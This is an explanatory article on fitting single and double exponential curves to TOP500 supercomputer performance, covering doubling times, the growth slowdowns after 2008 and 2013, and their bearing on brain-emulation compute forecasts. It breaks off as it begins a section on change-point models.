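# Fitting single and double exponential curves to supercomputer performance, and what they imply for brain-scale computing

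## What do the supercomputer lists record?

A supercomputer is a machine for calculations that would take an ordinary computer far too long, such as weather forecasts and physics simulations. Engineers measure its speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, usually an addition or a multiplication. A gigaflop/s is 10^9 FLOP/s, a teraflop/s 10^12, a petaflop/s 10^15 and an exaflop/s 10^18. The fastest reported machine of June 1993 ran at 59.7 gigaflop/s. The fastest of 2026 runs at 2.198 exaflop/s, about 37 million times as fast.

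Forecasters have fitted curves to this record and extrapolated them to estimate when a supercomputer might match the processing power of a human brain. The simplest curve is a single exponential, in which speed grows by the same factor every year. A double exponential lets the yearly growth factor rise or fall over time. The choice matters because two curves that are close over the recorded years can diverge quickly afterward.

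The standard record since 1993 has been the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest reported supercomputers published each June and November. Hans Meuer and Erich Strohmaier compiled the first edition as a one-off for a seminar at the University of Mannheim. According to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*, they wanted a definition of a supercomputer that would change with the technology. They knew of several hundred vector supercomputers (machines that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers), doubted that there were a thousand, and settled on 500. They also required a benchmark result, which kept out systems that did not work. That November they recalculated the list to see what had changed, and Strohmaier built a database that could track machines over time, in case they continued the list.

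Dongarra, Meuer and Strohmaier (1993) said the purpose of *TOP500 Supercomputer Sites* was to provide a better basis for statistics on high-performance computers. The list relies on reported results, so a machine whose owner submits none may never appear, however fast it is.

### Measured speed and peak speed

The benchmark is Linpack, whose modern form is called HPL (High-Performance Linpack). It solves a system of n linear equations in n unknowns. The system is dense, so nearly every unknown appears in nearly every equation, and the arithmetic is 64-bit, accurate to about 16 significant digits. Solving such a system by elimination takes roughly (2/3)n³ floating-point operations. A machine's speed is that count divided by the running time, and its best speed, called Rmax, determines its rank.

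Measured speed rises with problem size because the arithmetic grows with the cube of n but the data to store grows only with the square. On a large problem, the processors therefore do more work for each number they fetch from memory and spend less time idle. The first No. 1 machine was the CM-5, which Thinking Machines Corporation built for Los Alamos National Laboratory with 1,024 processors. TOP500's *CM-5/1024* lists, for example, an Rmax of 59.7 gigaflop/s on a problem of 52,224 equations and half that speed on one of 24,064. By the formula above, the larger problem took about 9.5 × 10^13 operations, or a little under half an hour at the measured speed.

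Rpeak, the theoretical maximum, is calculated without running the machine. It is the number of processor cores times the clock rate times the number of operations each core can complete per tick. LineShine, the Chinese machine that took first place in June 2026, has 13,789,440 cores running at 1.55 GHz, so its published Rpeak of 2.736 exaflop/s implies 128 operations per core per tick. According to a note with the June 1996 list (TOP500, 1996), Rpeak uses the chip's advertised clock rate. Some chips can temporarily run faster than this, so Rpeak is not a strict ceiling.

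The gap between Rmax and Rpeak varies a lot from machine to machine. The CM-5 reached 46% of its peak. In the table of leading systems in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), LineShine reaches 80%, and the American machines El Capitan and Aurora reach 64% and 51%. The order at the top also depends on which figure is used. El Capitan is second by Rmax, at 1.809 exaflop/s, but its Rpeak of 2.821 exaflop/s is higher than that of the first-placed machine. If a data set for curve fitting uses Rpeak for some years and Rmax for others, the switch can create a false twofold jump in performance.

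### No. 1, No. 500 and the sum

Forecasters usually take three series from the lists. Two are ranked performance, the Rmax of the machine at a fixed rank. No. 1 is the fastest reported computer, and No. 500 shows the minimum speed needed to make the list. The third is aggregate performance, the sum of Rmax over all 500 machines, which is a rough gauge of installed capacity.

| List | No. 1 machine | No. 1 | No. 500 | Sum of all 500 |
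|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | CM-5 | 59.7 gigaflop/s | below about 2.3 gigaflop/s | about 1.17 teraflop/s |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner | 1.026 petaflop/s | 9.0 teraflop/s | 11.7 petaflop/s |
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2 | 33.86 petaflop/s | 96.6 teraflop/s | 223 petaflop/s |
| November 2025 | El Capitan | 1.809 exaflop/s | 2.57 petaflop/s | 14.99 exaflop/s |
| June 2026 | LineShine | 2.198 exaflop/s | 2.66 petaflop/s | 18.74 exaflop/s |
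| November 2026 | LineShine | 2.198 exaflop/s | 2.857 petaflop/s | 19.57 exaflop/s |

The rows for 2008 and 2013 come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2008) and *Highlights* (2013). The 1993 sum comes indirectly from the announcement of the June 2005 list, which ScienceBlog (2005) carried. According to the announcement, the last-place machine in June 2005 ran at 1.166 teraflop/s, about the combined power of all 500 machines on the first list. That sum averages 2.3 gigaflop/s per machine, so the slowest machine on the first list cannot have exceeded that speed.

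TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) gives the new measurement of El Capitan. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (Balci, 2026) quotes the entry level and the sum for November 2025 from TOP500's highlights. The sum and entry level for November 2026 come from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026), and ServerNews' Russian report, *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), has the same numbers.

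The gap between the fastest and slowest computers on the list is large and can be expressed in years. Tianhe-1A was the fastest listed computer in the world in November 2010, at 2.57 petaflop/s. Fifteen years later that speed would have ranked last, and by June 2026 it would have been too slow for the list.

### Doubling time and decade time

Analysts plot the logarithm of performance against time, because on an ordinary graph all the figures before the last few years would lie flat along the bottom axis. On a logarithmic graph, equal vertical distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 petaflop/s is as tall as the step from 100 petaflop/s to 1 exaflop/s. Growth by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line. A steeper line means faster growth, and a bend means the growth rate has changed.

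Two numbers describe the slope. The doubling time is the number of years in which performance grows twofold, and the decade time is the number of years in which it grows tenfold (a "decade" here is a factor of ten, and has nothing to do with ten years). Between any two points,

decade time = years elapsed ÷ log₁₀(later speed ÷ earlier speed).

Since ten is two multiplied by itself 3.32 times, the doubling time is the decade time divided by 3.32.

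The speed of the No. 1 machine rose from 59.7 gigaflop/s in June 1993 to 33.86 petaflop/s in June 2013, a factor of about 567,000, or 10^5.75. Dividing twenty years by 5.75 gives a decade time (the time for a tenfold increase) of 3.48 years. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so the doubling time was 1.05 years. This estimate uses only the two end points, whereas a proper fit would use all forty or so lists. It also doesn't cover the years after 2013, when growth was slower.

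### How the three series move

The No. 1 series moves in steps. It stays flat or nearly flat while one machine leads for several lists, then jumps when another displaces it. R&D World dates Roadrunner's time in first place from June 2008 to June 2009, and its successor Jaguar's, at 1.759 petaflop/s, from November 2009 to June 2010. El Capitan led from November 2024 until LineShine entered the list for the first time with a result 22% faster. The timing of each step depends on when an owner submitted a result, and therefore on budgets and disclosure decisions as well as chip technology.

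A single new machine can shift the measured growth rate of No. 1. Titan led the list in November 2012 at 17.59 petaflop/s, and Tianhe-2 led it six months later at nearly twice that. Measured from June 2008, the performance of No. 1 grew tenfold every 3.65 years if the series ends with Titan and every 3.29 years if it ends with Tianhe-2. The same change of end date moves the tenfold time only from 3.94 to 3.91 years for the sum and from 4.84 to 4.85 years for No. 500.

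The sum is steadier than No. 1 in that example, but a small number of machines dominate it. HPCwire (2013) reported that the top 17 systems supplied half of the total in November 2013. By June 2026, the top nine supplied half, and the top five supplied 39%. LineShine's arrival accounts for well over half of the 25% jump in the sum between November 2025 and June 2026. Over the following six months, the top ten did not change and the sum rose by 4.4%. Some of the jumps in No. 1 therefore also appear in the sum, but they are smaller. The sum is also a poor guide to when a single machine will reach a given target, because the 500 machines are in different countries and nobody can run one program across them.

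No. 500 is the smoothest of the three because a new machine, however large, moves those below it down by only one place. LineShine raised the No. 1 figure by 22% and by itself added the equivalent of 15% to the previous sum, but it affected the No. 500 figure exactly as much as a machine of 3 petaflop/s would have. The entry level rises far only when many owners install new machines at about the same time, so No. 500 is a good gauge of the general pace of the field. It is less useful for questions about the largest computers because it runs many years behind them.

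### The fewest new machines on record

The entry level depends on turnover, because it moves only when new machines displace old ones. TOP500 usually reports turnover by giving the rank that the machine now in last place held, or would have held, on the previous list. A low number means that many machines dropped off in the six months between lists.

| List | Place of the new No. 500 on the previous list | Rise in entry level over six months |
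|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | 299 | 37% |
| June 2008 | 200 | 53% |
| June 2013 | 322 | 26% |
| June 2014 | 384 | 13% |
| June 2026 | 475 | 4% |

The June 2008 list had the highest turnover in the project's history up to then. TOP500 attributed this to quad-core processors, which Linpack exploits very well and which had spread through the whole list within months. By June 2014 turnover was the lowest in two decades, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2014), though it was still high compared with turnover in 2026.

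TOP500 (2026) counted 27 new systems on the November 2026 list, the fewest ever "by a wide margin". The Next Platform (2025) had counted 45 a year earlier, which was already a small number. (The June 2026 list had more than the 25 newcomers that its entry in the table might seem to imply, because new machines also fill places that open higher up when systems leave the list.) The biggest newcomer in November 2026, South Korea's Hangang, entered at No. 12 with 342.6 petaflop/s. Even so, the entry level rose by 7.3%, faster than in the previous six months.

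TOP500 says technical progress has not stopped. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports TOP500's explanation that companies building AI data centres have made memory and other components hard to get. If that is right, performance at No. 500 now depends on who can buy hardware as well as on how fast hardware is improving, so the No. 500 series is a less reliable gauge of the field than it was. At No. 1, LineShine has the same figure in November 2026 as in June, so the new list adds a data point to a curve fitted to No. 1 but does not add a new machine.

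## How is a single exponential fitted, and what did the early fits find?

A fit that uses every list, and not only the two end points, starts from the equation of a single exponential,

P(t) = P₀ × 10^(bt),

where P is performance, t is time in years and P₀ is the performance that the curve gives at t = 0. Taking the base-10 logarithm of both sides produces a straight line:

y = a + bt, where y = log₁₀ P and a = log₁₀ P₀.

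Real machines never lie exactly on a line, so the analyst looks for the line that misses them by the least. The usual rule is least squares: square the vertical distance from each point to the line, add up the squares, and choose the a and b that make the total as small as possible. The solution is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ Σ(t − t̄)² and a = ȳ − b·t̄,

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages of t and y. The slope b is the number of tenfold increases per year. The decade time is therefore 1/b. The doubling time is 0.301/b, because the logarithm of 2 is 0.301, and the yearly growth factor is 10^b.

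The people who compile the TOP500 draw their projection lines this way. Strohmaier (1999), in *The marketplace for high performance computers*, called the method linear regression on the logarithmic scale. Meuer and Gietl (2012), in *Supercomputers*, still used a least-squares fit to the logarithms, by then with data from 39 lists.

### A worked example with five machines

The table uses five No. 1 machines to illustrate the arithmetic. In it, t is the number of years since June 1993, and speeds are in gigaflop/s. The last two columns give the speeds on two curves, one fitted to the logarithms of the speeds and the other to the speeds themselves.

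| List | No. 1 machine | t | Measured speed | y | Fit to logarithms | Fit to raw speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | CM-5 | 0 | 59.7 | 1.776 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| June 1999 | ASCI Red | 6 | 2,100 | 3.322 | 2,650 | 2,030 |
| June 2003 | Earth Simulator | 10 | 35,860 | 4.555 | 37,600 | 32,300 |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner | 15 | 1,026,000 | 6.011 | 1,035,000 | 1,026,000 |
| June 2012 | Sequoia | 19 | 16,320,000 | 7.213 | 14,700,000 | 16,320,000 |

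The average of t is 10 and the average of y is 4.575. The numerator of b is 63.92 and the denominator is 222, so b is 0.2879 and a is 1.696. That gives a decade time of 3.47 years, a doubling time of 12.5 months and growth by a factor of 1.94 a year. The fit is close for a series that rose by a factor of 273,000. The largest miss is ASCI Red, which was 21% slower than the line.

Five points are still very few, and the choice of points affects the answer. Roadrunner and Sequoia were both new to the list on the dates used here, and the top performance tends to be above its trend when a new machine has just taken first place. Meuer and Gietl used all 39 lists, including the flat stretches when one machine stayed first, and found a doubling time of 13.2 months. The five-point fit moves in the same direction, to 12.7 months, when it also includes Intel's XP/S140, which TOP500 (1994) lists in first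 place in June 1994 at 143.4 gigaflop/s.

### Why the logarithms matter

The same model can also be fitted without logarithms, by choosing P₀ and b to minimise the squared errors in gigaflop/s. This gives a different answer because the same percentage error is much larger in gigaflop/s on a faster machine. A 10% miss on Sequoia is 1.6 petaflop/s, about 27,000 times the entire speed of the CM-5, and squaring makes the imbalance far worse. The raw fit therefore runs almost exactly through the last two machines, and the first three hardly affect it. It puts the CM-5 at 32 gigaflop/s, little more than half its real speed, but that miss adds practically nothing to the total squared error.

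In this example the raw fit gives a decade time of 3.33 years, close to the logarithmic fit's 3.47, only because the last two machines happen to lie near the long-run trend. If Sequoia had missed the June 2012 list, Japan's K Computer would have stayed in first place at 10.51 petaflop/s. The decade time would then have risen from 3.47 to 3.57 years in the logarithmic fit, and from 3.33 to 3.95 years in the raw fit.

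A fit to logarithms measures errors as ratios, so a machine twice as fast as the trend line counts the same as one half as fast, whatever the year. This suits supercomputers, whose speeds scatter around the trend by percentages rather than by a fixed number of gigaflop/s. However, it gives a machine from 1993 as much influence as a recent one, which is a drawback for forecasting only the next few years. For that purpose, a forecaster would do better to drop the old lists than to fit the raw speeds, because even a short raw fit depends heavily on its newest machine.

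Taking logarithms also means that a constant factor doesn't affect the slope. If every machine reached 70% of its theoretical peak, a plot of Rmax would lie below a plot of Rpeak by the same distance everywhere, and the two slopes would be identical. Actual efficiencies vary, but the effect on the slope has been small. Sandberg and Bostrom, whose fit is described below, got the same decade time from both measures.

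### Growth rates from 1999 to 2012

Using six years of lists, Strohmaier found that the performance of No. 500 doubled every year, while No. 1, No. 10, No. 100 and the sum of all 500 each grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year, give or take 0.07. The same paper gives No. 500's performance on each of the first 13 lists, from 0.422 gigaflop/s in June 1993 (a Fujitsu VP200) to 24.73 gigaflop/s in June 1999. A least-squares line through the logarithms of those values gives growth by a factor of 2.01 a year, which matches the published doubling.

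Dror Feitelson, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, studied the same question using only the year-end lists. In *On the Interpretation of Top500 Data*, he modelled the entry level as growing by a factor of 2.05 a year. The small difference seems to come from the choice of lists, because the six November values in Strohmaier's table give 2.04.

The compilers repeated the fits as more lists appeared. Dongarra, Meuer and colleagues, in *Biannual Top-500 Computer Lists Track Changing Environments For Scientific Computing*, gave the same growth rates as in 1999. Strohmaier and Meuer (2003), in *Supercomputing*, fitted exponentials to No. 1, No. 500 and the sum and extended them to 2010, but reported dates rather than growth rates. They expected a 100-teraflop/s machine by 2005 and a one-petaflop/s machine towards the end of the decade. Roadrunner reached one petaflop/s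 in June 2008. Using data through 2004, Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues (2005), in *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing*, lowered the growth rate for No. 500 from 2.0 to 1.9 a year and kept the rates for No. 1 and the sum at 1.8.

Feitelson's later paper is the source of a figure that other writers have quoted loosely. Feitelson, in *The Supercomputer Industry in Light of the Top500 Data*, reported a doubling time of 13.5 months for No. 500 and 16.6 months for No. 16, using the November lists from 1997 to 2003. He judged the highest ranks too noisy to fit. He also combined growth over time with the way speed falls off down the list, and obtained a formula for any rank r in any year t:

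Rmax(r, t) = Rmax(r₀, t₀) × (r₀/r)^0.7 × 2^((t − t₀)/1.15).

The 1.15 is an average doubling time in years. Applied to the No. 500 machine of 1997, at 9,513 megaflop/s, the formula gives 1,091,848 megaflop/s for the No. 100 machine of 2003. The real value was 1,142,000, so the error is under 5%. Both years lie inside the period he fitted, so the example checks how well the formula summarises the data and does not test its forecasts.

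*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for copying a particular brain into software, uses these growth rates to estimate when computers might be fast enough. Sandberg and Bostrom cite Feitelson's 13.5 months as the doubling time of the listed machines over 1993–2003 and convert it to a tenfold increase every 3.82 years. But Feitelson's figure is for No. 500 over 1997–2003, and 13.5 months converts to 3.74 years. The 3.82 matches his average doubling time of 1.15 years instead. Their own fit to the full data set for 1993–2008 gave 3.7 years, which they describe as slightly faster growth, but it is almost the same as the correct 3.74.

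In a 2008 talk, Hans Meuer said the performance of the No. 1 supercomputer had doubled every 14 months over the previous 15 years, according to Oil IT Journal's *TOP500 founder looks back at high performance computing (HPC)*. In a lecture at the House of Lords in April 2012, two months before Sequoia appeared, he put the doubling time at 13.2 months. Computer Weekly's *Supercomputers will reach 'exascale' speeds within decade* and the published version of the lecture both give this figure.

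Each source gives only one of the three measures of growth, so the table converts the rest.

| Source | Series and years | Yearly factor | Doubling time (months) | Decade time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feitelson | No. 500, to 1998 | 2.05 | 11.6 | 3.21 |
| Strohmaier | No. 500, 1993–1999 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 3.32 |
| Strohmaier | No. 1 and sum, 1993–1999 | 1.8 | 14.2 | 3.92 |
| Feitelson | No. 500, 1997–2003 | 1.85 | 13.5 | 3.74 |
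| Feitelson | No. 16, 1997–2003 | 1.65 | 16.6 | 4.60 |
| Strohmaier and colleagues | No. 500, 1993–2004 | 1.9 | 13.0 | 3.59 |
| Oil IT Journal | No. 1, 15 years to 2008 | 1.81 | 14 | 3.88 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Full data set, 1993–2008 | 1.86 | 13.4 | 3.7 |
| Meuer and Gietl | No. 1, 1993–2012 | 1.88 | 13.2 | 3.65 |
| Meuer and Gietl | No. 500, 1993–2012 | 1.90 | 13 | 3.60 |

The fits to No. 1 agree closely. Going from one petaflop/s to one exaflop/s takes ten doublings, so a difference of one month in the doubling time moves the arrival date by only ten months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the fits use the same series of lists and the later ones mostly reuse the earlier data.

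### The No. 500 formula and its unit

For the computing power available to a brain emulation project, Sandberg and Bostrom used the last machine on the list and not the first. They thought that a major research project could very likely get a machine of that class, at a cost of around $10 million. Their formula is

[FLOPS] = 8.996·10^6 × 10^((t − 2008)/D), with D = 3.92.

The unit on the left is wrong. As written, the formula gives 9 megaflop/s for the slowest machine on the list in 2008, but in June 2008 that machine ran at 9.0 teraflop/s, a million times as fast. The number is right if the unit is megaflop/s. According to the next sentence in their report, more powerful computers offer up to two orders of magnitude more. This supports the megaflop/s reading, because Roadrunner was 114 times as fast as a machine of 9.0 teraflop/s, but about a hundred million times as fast as one of 9 megaflop/s.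 The formula for supercomputer performance per dollar, a few lines down, is also in megaflop/s.

The corrected formula is 8.996·10^12 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.92) FLOP/s. Here t = 2008 has to mean June of that year, because the TOP500 entry level for November was 12.64 teraflop/s. The printed unit is off by a factor of a million, or six tenfold steps, so taking it at face value makes every date 6 × 3.92, or about 23.5, years too late.

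The decade time of 3.92 years is also odd, and Sandberg and Bostrom give no derivation for it. The entry level rose from 0.422 gigaflop/s in June 1993 to 9.0 teraflop/s in June 2008, which is tenfold every 3.47 years. A decade time of 3.92 years matches growth by a factor of 1.8 a year, the rate that the TOP500 compilers had published for No. 1 and the sum but not for No. 500. Sandberg and Bostrom may have taken it from there, or the match may be a coincidence. Either way, the formula assumes slower growth than the entry level had shown up to 2008, and after ten years it gives less than half the speed that the faster rate would.

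### More processors in every machine

All these growth rates are higher than that of a single chip. The usual comparison is with Moore's Law, which the TOP500 compilers took to mean that processor performance doubles every 18 months, or grows by a factor of 1.58 a year. Supercomputers improve faster because they divide their work among a growing number of processors. A supercomputer's speed is roughly the number of processors times the speed of each, so when both grow exponentially, their yearly growth factors multiply and their slopes on a logarithmic graph add.

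Strohmaier and colleagues split the growth in performance from 1993 to 2004 into growth in the number of processors and growth in speed per processor. They excluded one class of machine whose huge numbers of very weak processors would have distorted the averages. The number of processors grew by a factor of 1.29 a year and speed per processor by 1.40, which multiply to give 1.8. On a logarithmic scale, the number of processors accounts for 43% of the growth and speed per processor for 57%. Speed per processor grew more slowly than Moore's Law predicts. They suggest this may be because ordinary microprocessors were replacing more powerful vector processors.

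On its own, growth by a factor of 1.40 a year gives a tenfold increase every 6.8 years. Sandberg and Bostrom found 7.1 years for off-the-shelf computers, measured in millions of instructions per second. The benchmarks differ, so the match is only rough, but it fits their explanation that supercomputers were improving faster because the number of processors per machine was also rising exponentially.

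Feitelson had reached the same conclusion by subtraction. If a machine at a given rank doubles in speed every year, and faster chips supply two-thirds of a doubling a year, the number of processors must supply the remaining third and so double every three years. This matched the lists, where the smallest microprocessor-based machine near the bottom had 14 processors in 1995 and 32 in 1998. In a later paper, with data through 2003, he found the same three-year doubling.

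Feitelson noted that from 1997 the largest machines seemed to hit a ceiling of about 10,000 processors, which left them to rely on faster chips while smaller machines could still add processors. That would explain why performance grew more slowly at No. 16 than at No. 500. He thought the main obstacle was managing so many processors, especially keeping the machine running when some of them failed. He expected the ceiling to break, and pointed to IBM's BlueGene/L, which was designed with 65,536 processing nodes. By 2012 the doubling times for No. 1 and No. 500 were almost equal, as one would expect if the ceiling had broken.

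Two of the machines in the worked example show that performance grew mainly through adding processors, not through making each one faster. The Earth Simulator had 5,120 vector processors, each contributing 7.0 gigaflop/s to its measured speed. Sequoia, which took first place ten years after the Earth Simulator did, had 1,572,864 cores at 10.4 gigaflop/s each. (A core is a complete processor, and by then one chip held several.) Speed per processor had risen by less than half, while the number of processors had grown 307-fold. This pair exaggerates the general trend, since vector processors were unusually fast for their time. But core counts grew beyond the top machines too, with the average on the list rising from 3,290 to 4,850 in the six months to June 2008, according to TOP500.

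A straight line through the total speed therefore assumes that both parts will keep growing. Chips improve through better manufacturing, while adding processors takes more money, floor space, cooling and electricity. The average machine in the top ten drew 1.32 megawatts in June 2008, and the figures that Meuer and Gietl give for June 2012 average 4.35 megawatts. Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2008 that energy, cooling and space might soon limit the growth in parallelism. Progress slowed soon afterwards, whatever the cause. Koomey found in *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* that the top machine's speed doubled every year from 2002 to 2009, but only every 2.3 years over the following decade.

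## How does the fitting window change the growth rate?

Koomey describes a slowdown in the performance growth of the top machine. The other two series have also slowed, but at different times and by different amounts. The table below gives the doubling time in years, with the annual growth factor in brackets. Both are calculated from only the first and last June lists of each period.

| Period | No. 1 | Sum of all 500 | No. 500 |
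|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2008 | 1.07 (1.92) | 1.13 (1.85) | 1.04 (1.94) |
| 2008–2013 | 0.99 (2.01) | 1.18 (1.80) | 1.46 (1.61) |
| 2013–2026 | 2.16 (1.38) | 2.03 (1.41) | 2.72 (1.29) |
| 1993–2013 | 1.05 (1.94) | 1.14 (1.84) | 1.12 (1.85) |
| 1993–2026 | 1.31 (1.70) | 1.38 (1.65) | 1.46 (1.61) |

No. 500 slowed first and by the most. Its doubling time lengthened by five months after 2008, when No. 1 was still growing as fast as before and the sum's growth rate had hardly changed. Since 2013, No. 500's doubling time has been 2.6 times as long as it was before 2008, compared with 2.0 times for No. 1 and 1.8 times for the sum.

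Fitted over the whole record, the speed of the No. 1 machine doubles every 1.31 years, but growth was faster than that before 2013 and has been slower since. The top machine doubled in speed 19 times between 1993 and 2013 and six times between 2013 and 2026. If the earlier pace had continued, the No. 1 machine of June 2026 would have run at about 186 exaflop/s, 85 times the speed of LineShine.

The entry level has since slowed a second time. TOP500 (2020) put it at 1.23 petaflop/s in June 2020 and described a "flattening performance growth curve" when announcing the next list. The entry level doubled every 1.9 years from June 2013 to June 2020, and every 5.4 years from June 2020 to June 2026. The November lists of 2020 and 2026 also give 5.4 years, so the result doesn't come from one odd list. The sum kept doubling about every two years because very large machines supplied much of the new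 capacity. In June 2020 the average machine on the list was 3.6 times as fast as the slowest, and in June 2026 it was 14 times as fast.

### Who found the break, and how

Horst Simon, one of the list's compilers, told TOP500 in an interview that he became convinced in 2012 that performance growth was slowing. He also calculated the list's Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all machines are equally fast and approaches 1 when one machine has nearly all the speed. He concluded that the list was becoming more top-heavy.

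By June 2014 the slowdown was visible in the sum, and TOP500 remarked on it in the notes to that month's list. The sum had grown by 23% in a year, compared with 54% in the year to November 2013, when it rose from 162 to 250 petaflop/s by TOP500's figures.

Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) give the fullest account in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*. They split the No. 500 series at 2008 and fitted one exponential to each side, then did the same for average performance with a split at 2013. They put growth before 2008 at a factor of 1.91 a year, and growth of No. 500 after 2008 at 1.55. Over eleven years, the first rate multiplies performance about a thousandfold and the second about a hundredfold. They report no statistical test of either date and no comparison with other dates. For No. 1, they fitted a single exponential to the November lists from 1993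 to 2014 and got a factor of 1.89 a year, which is consistent with the table above, where No. 1 has no slowdown before 2013.

In *Green HPC* (2024), Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues plotted the speed of the No. 1 machine and the average of the list, and saw a "clear breaking point" in the second half of 2013. In *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), they again put the break in 2013 and found that growth since then matches Moore's Law. They read the break off a plot in both papers and report no test for it.

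The two groups use different versions of Moore's Law. Strohmaier and colleagues (2015) define it as growth by a factor of 1.59 a year, so 1.55 is slightly below it. Benhari and colleagues (2025) use a doubling every two years, which is a factor of 1.41 a year. Since 2013, the sum has grown at almost exactly that rate, but No. 500 has grown much more slowly.

In their 2024 paper, Benhari and colleagues also give an average doubling time of 1.87 years for measured performance overall, which is hard to reconcile with the lists. The average machine doubled in speed every 1.3 years between June 1993 and June 2020, so 1.87 years is too long for the whole record. It is much closer to the pace since 2013. The researchers removed incomplete entries and outliers before the analysis, which may account for some of the difference.

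The dates 2008 and 2013 are compatible because 2008 applies to the bottom of the list and 2013 to the top and the average.

### Why growth slowed

In their 2015 paper, Strohmaier and colleagues traced the slowdown at the bottom of the list to slower growth in the number of processors per machine. They counted sockets, each of which holds one processor chip with any number of cores. They included only machines new to each list and excluded those with vector processors, accelerators (extra chips, such as graphics processors, that do much of the arithmetic) or other special designs. Speed per socket grew by a factor of 1.45 a year both before and after 2008. The number of sockets per machine grew by a factor of 1.29 a year up to 2008 and 1.07 a year afterward. Multiplying 1.45 by 1.07 gives 1.55, the yearly growth factor they found for No. 500 after 2008.

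This evidence suggests that buyers stopped adding processors as quickly as before, while the processors kept improving. But the calculation covers only part of the list, and it would be hard to extend to the present because 58% of the listed machines had accelerators by November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

A second explanation for the slowdown is the end of Dennard scaling. For decades, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so manufacturers could fit more on a chip and run them faster without the chip getting hotter. Once this stopped, faster clocks meant more heat. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the slowdown to 2008 and attributes it to this change. Milojicic and colleagues, whose work Benhari and colleagues summarise, gave the same cause.

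The socket data support only part of this explanation. Speed per core did stagnate in the second half of the 2000s, as expected if clock rates could no longer rise. But manufacturers put more cores on each chip, and speed per socket grew as before. The end of Dennard scaling therefore can't have slowed the No. 500 series by slowing processor improvement, but it could have done so through electricity costs. A buyer who adds sockets has to power and cool them all, and the energy efficiency of chips now improves more slowly than it used to.

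Three No. 1 machines show how much power draw matters at the top of the list. A machine's speed is its power draw multiplied by its speed per watt, so growth in speed can be split into growth in power draw and growth in speed per watt.

| No. 1 machine | List | Speed (petaflop/s) | Power (megawatts) | Gigaflop/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner | June 2008 | 1.026 | 2.345 | 0.44 |
| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | 33.86 | 17.8 | 1.90 |
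| LineShine | June 2026 | 2,198 | 42.22 | 52.1 |

Between Roadrunner and Tianhe-2, power grew by a factor of 1.50 a year and speed per watt by 1.34. Between Tianhe-2 and LineShine, power grew by only 1.07 a year, while speed per watt still grew by 1.29. On a logarithmic scale, slower growth in power accounts for about 90% of the slowdown in performance growth between the two periods. That share is based on three machines and depends heavily on Tianhe-2; it would be smaller if the middle machine had used less power. The power figures come from TOP500 for Roadrunner, Peter Lobner for Tianhe-2 and Tom's Hardware for LineShine.

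Power use could not have kept growing at the earlier rate for long. Thirteen more years of growth by a factor of 1.50 a year would have raised the top machine's power use from 17.8 megawatts to about 3,500. Cost was already a concern in 2008, when, according to Benhari and colleagues, running a supercomputer cost more than buying and maintaining it. In their 2025 paper, they found that the average electricity use of listed machines was almost constant from 2014 to 2018, then rose until 2023. The flat years are consistent with a limit on what owners would pay for power, but the later increase suggests that the limit could rise.

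Some buyers may also have delayed purchases. The Next Platform argued that the race to the first exaflop/s machine led some users to wait until the new technology had proved itself. That delay would have lasted a few years, so it can't easily explain a slowdown that has lasted since 2013, a period in which the first exascale machines both took and lost first place.

Owners have also kept their machines longer. Until about 2012, roughly 190 machines on each list were new (about 380 a year), according to Strohmaier and colleagues. Benhari and colleagues (2025) put the number at about 100 a year since 2020, and point out that replacing a fifth of the list each year implies an average stay of about five years. HPCwire (2015) reported that the list's compilers thought turnover in the top ten had been slowing since 2008.

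Owners who keep their machines longer buy fewer new ones, so fewer old machines drop off the bottom of the list and the speed of No. 500 grows more slowly. The slowdown is also part of the reason owners keep machines longer, because they have much less reason to replace a machine after two years if the new one is twice as fast rather than four times as fast. The component shortage that the list's compilers reported in 2026 would reduce the number of new machines even if owners wanted to replace their old ones.

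### Rolling windows

A rolling window avoids the need to choose a break date in advance. The analyst fits a line to a fixed number of years, moves the window forward by one list, fits again, and plots the slopes in order. A lasting change in the growth rate appears as a lasting change in the slope.

The 2015 paper by Strohmaier and colleagues gives the speed of the No. 1 machine on every November list from 1993 to 2014. (The column heading says gigaflop/s, but the values are in teraflop/s.) Fitting a least-squares line to the logarithms of the speeds on five consecutive November lists gives doubling times from 0.87 years, for 2001–2005, to 1.48 years, for 1997–2001. The largest change between neighbouring windows is the drop from 1.48 years for 1997–2001 to 0.90 years for 1998–2002, because the later window includes the Earth Simulator, which was five times as fast as the previous leader.

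With eleven lists in each window, the doubling time stays between 1.01 and 1.14 years. The longer window averages out the effect of individual new machines and shows a steady growth rate up to 2014.

A long window gives steadier estimates but responds late to a real change. The last of the eleven-list windows covers 2004–2014 and gives a doubling time of 1.10 years, well within the earlier range. The break at the top of the list had already happened by then, but only two of the eleven lists came after it. A five-list window would have shown the change sooner, but in 2014 nobody could have distinguished it from the noise that such a window had always produced.

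Sandberg and Bostrom's brain emulation roadmap used 20-year windows for a different series, processing power per dollar. A tenfold improvement took about 4.4, 8.7 or 3.5 years, depending on the window. At those rates, a thousandfold improvement takes 13, 26 or 10.5 years. Windows that long should smooth out the effects of most individual machines, so the differences probably reflect real changes of pace. This variation also means that 20 years of data are not enough to determine the growth rate for the next 20.

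### Estimating the date of a break

A change-point model treats the date of the break as one more unknown. The simplest version consists of two straight lines that meet:

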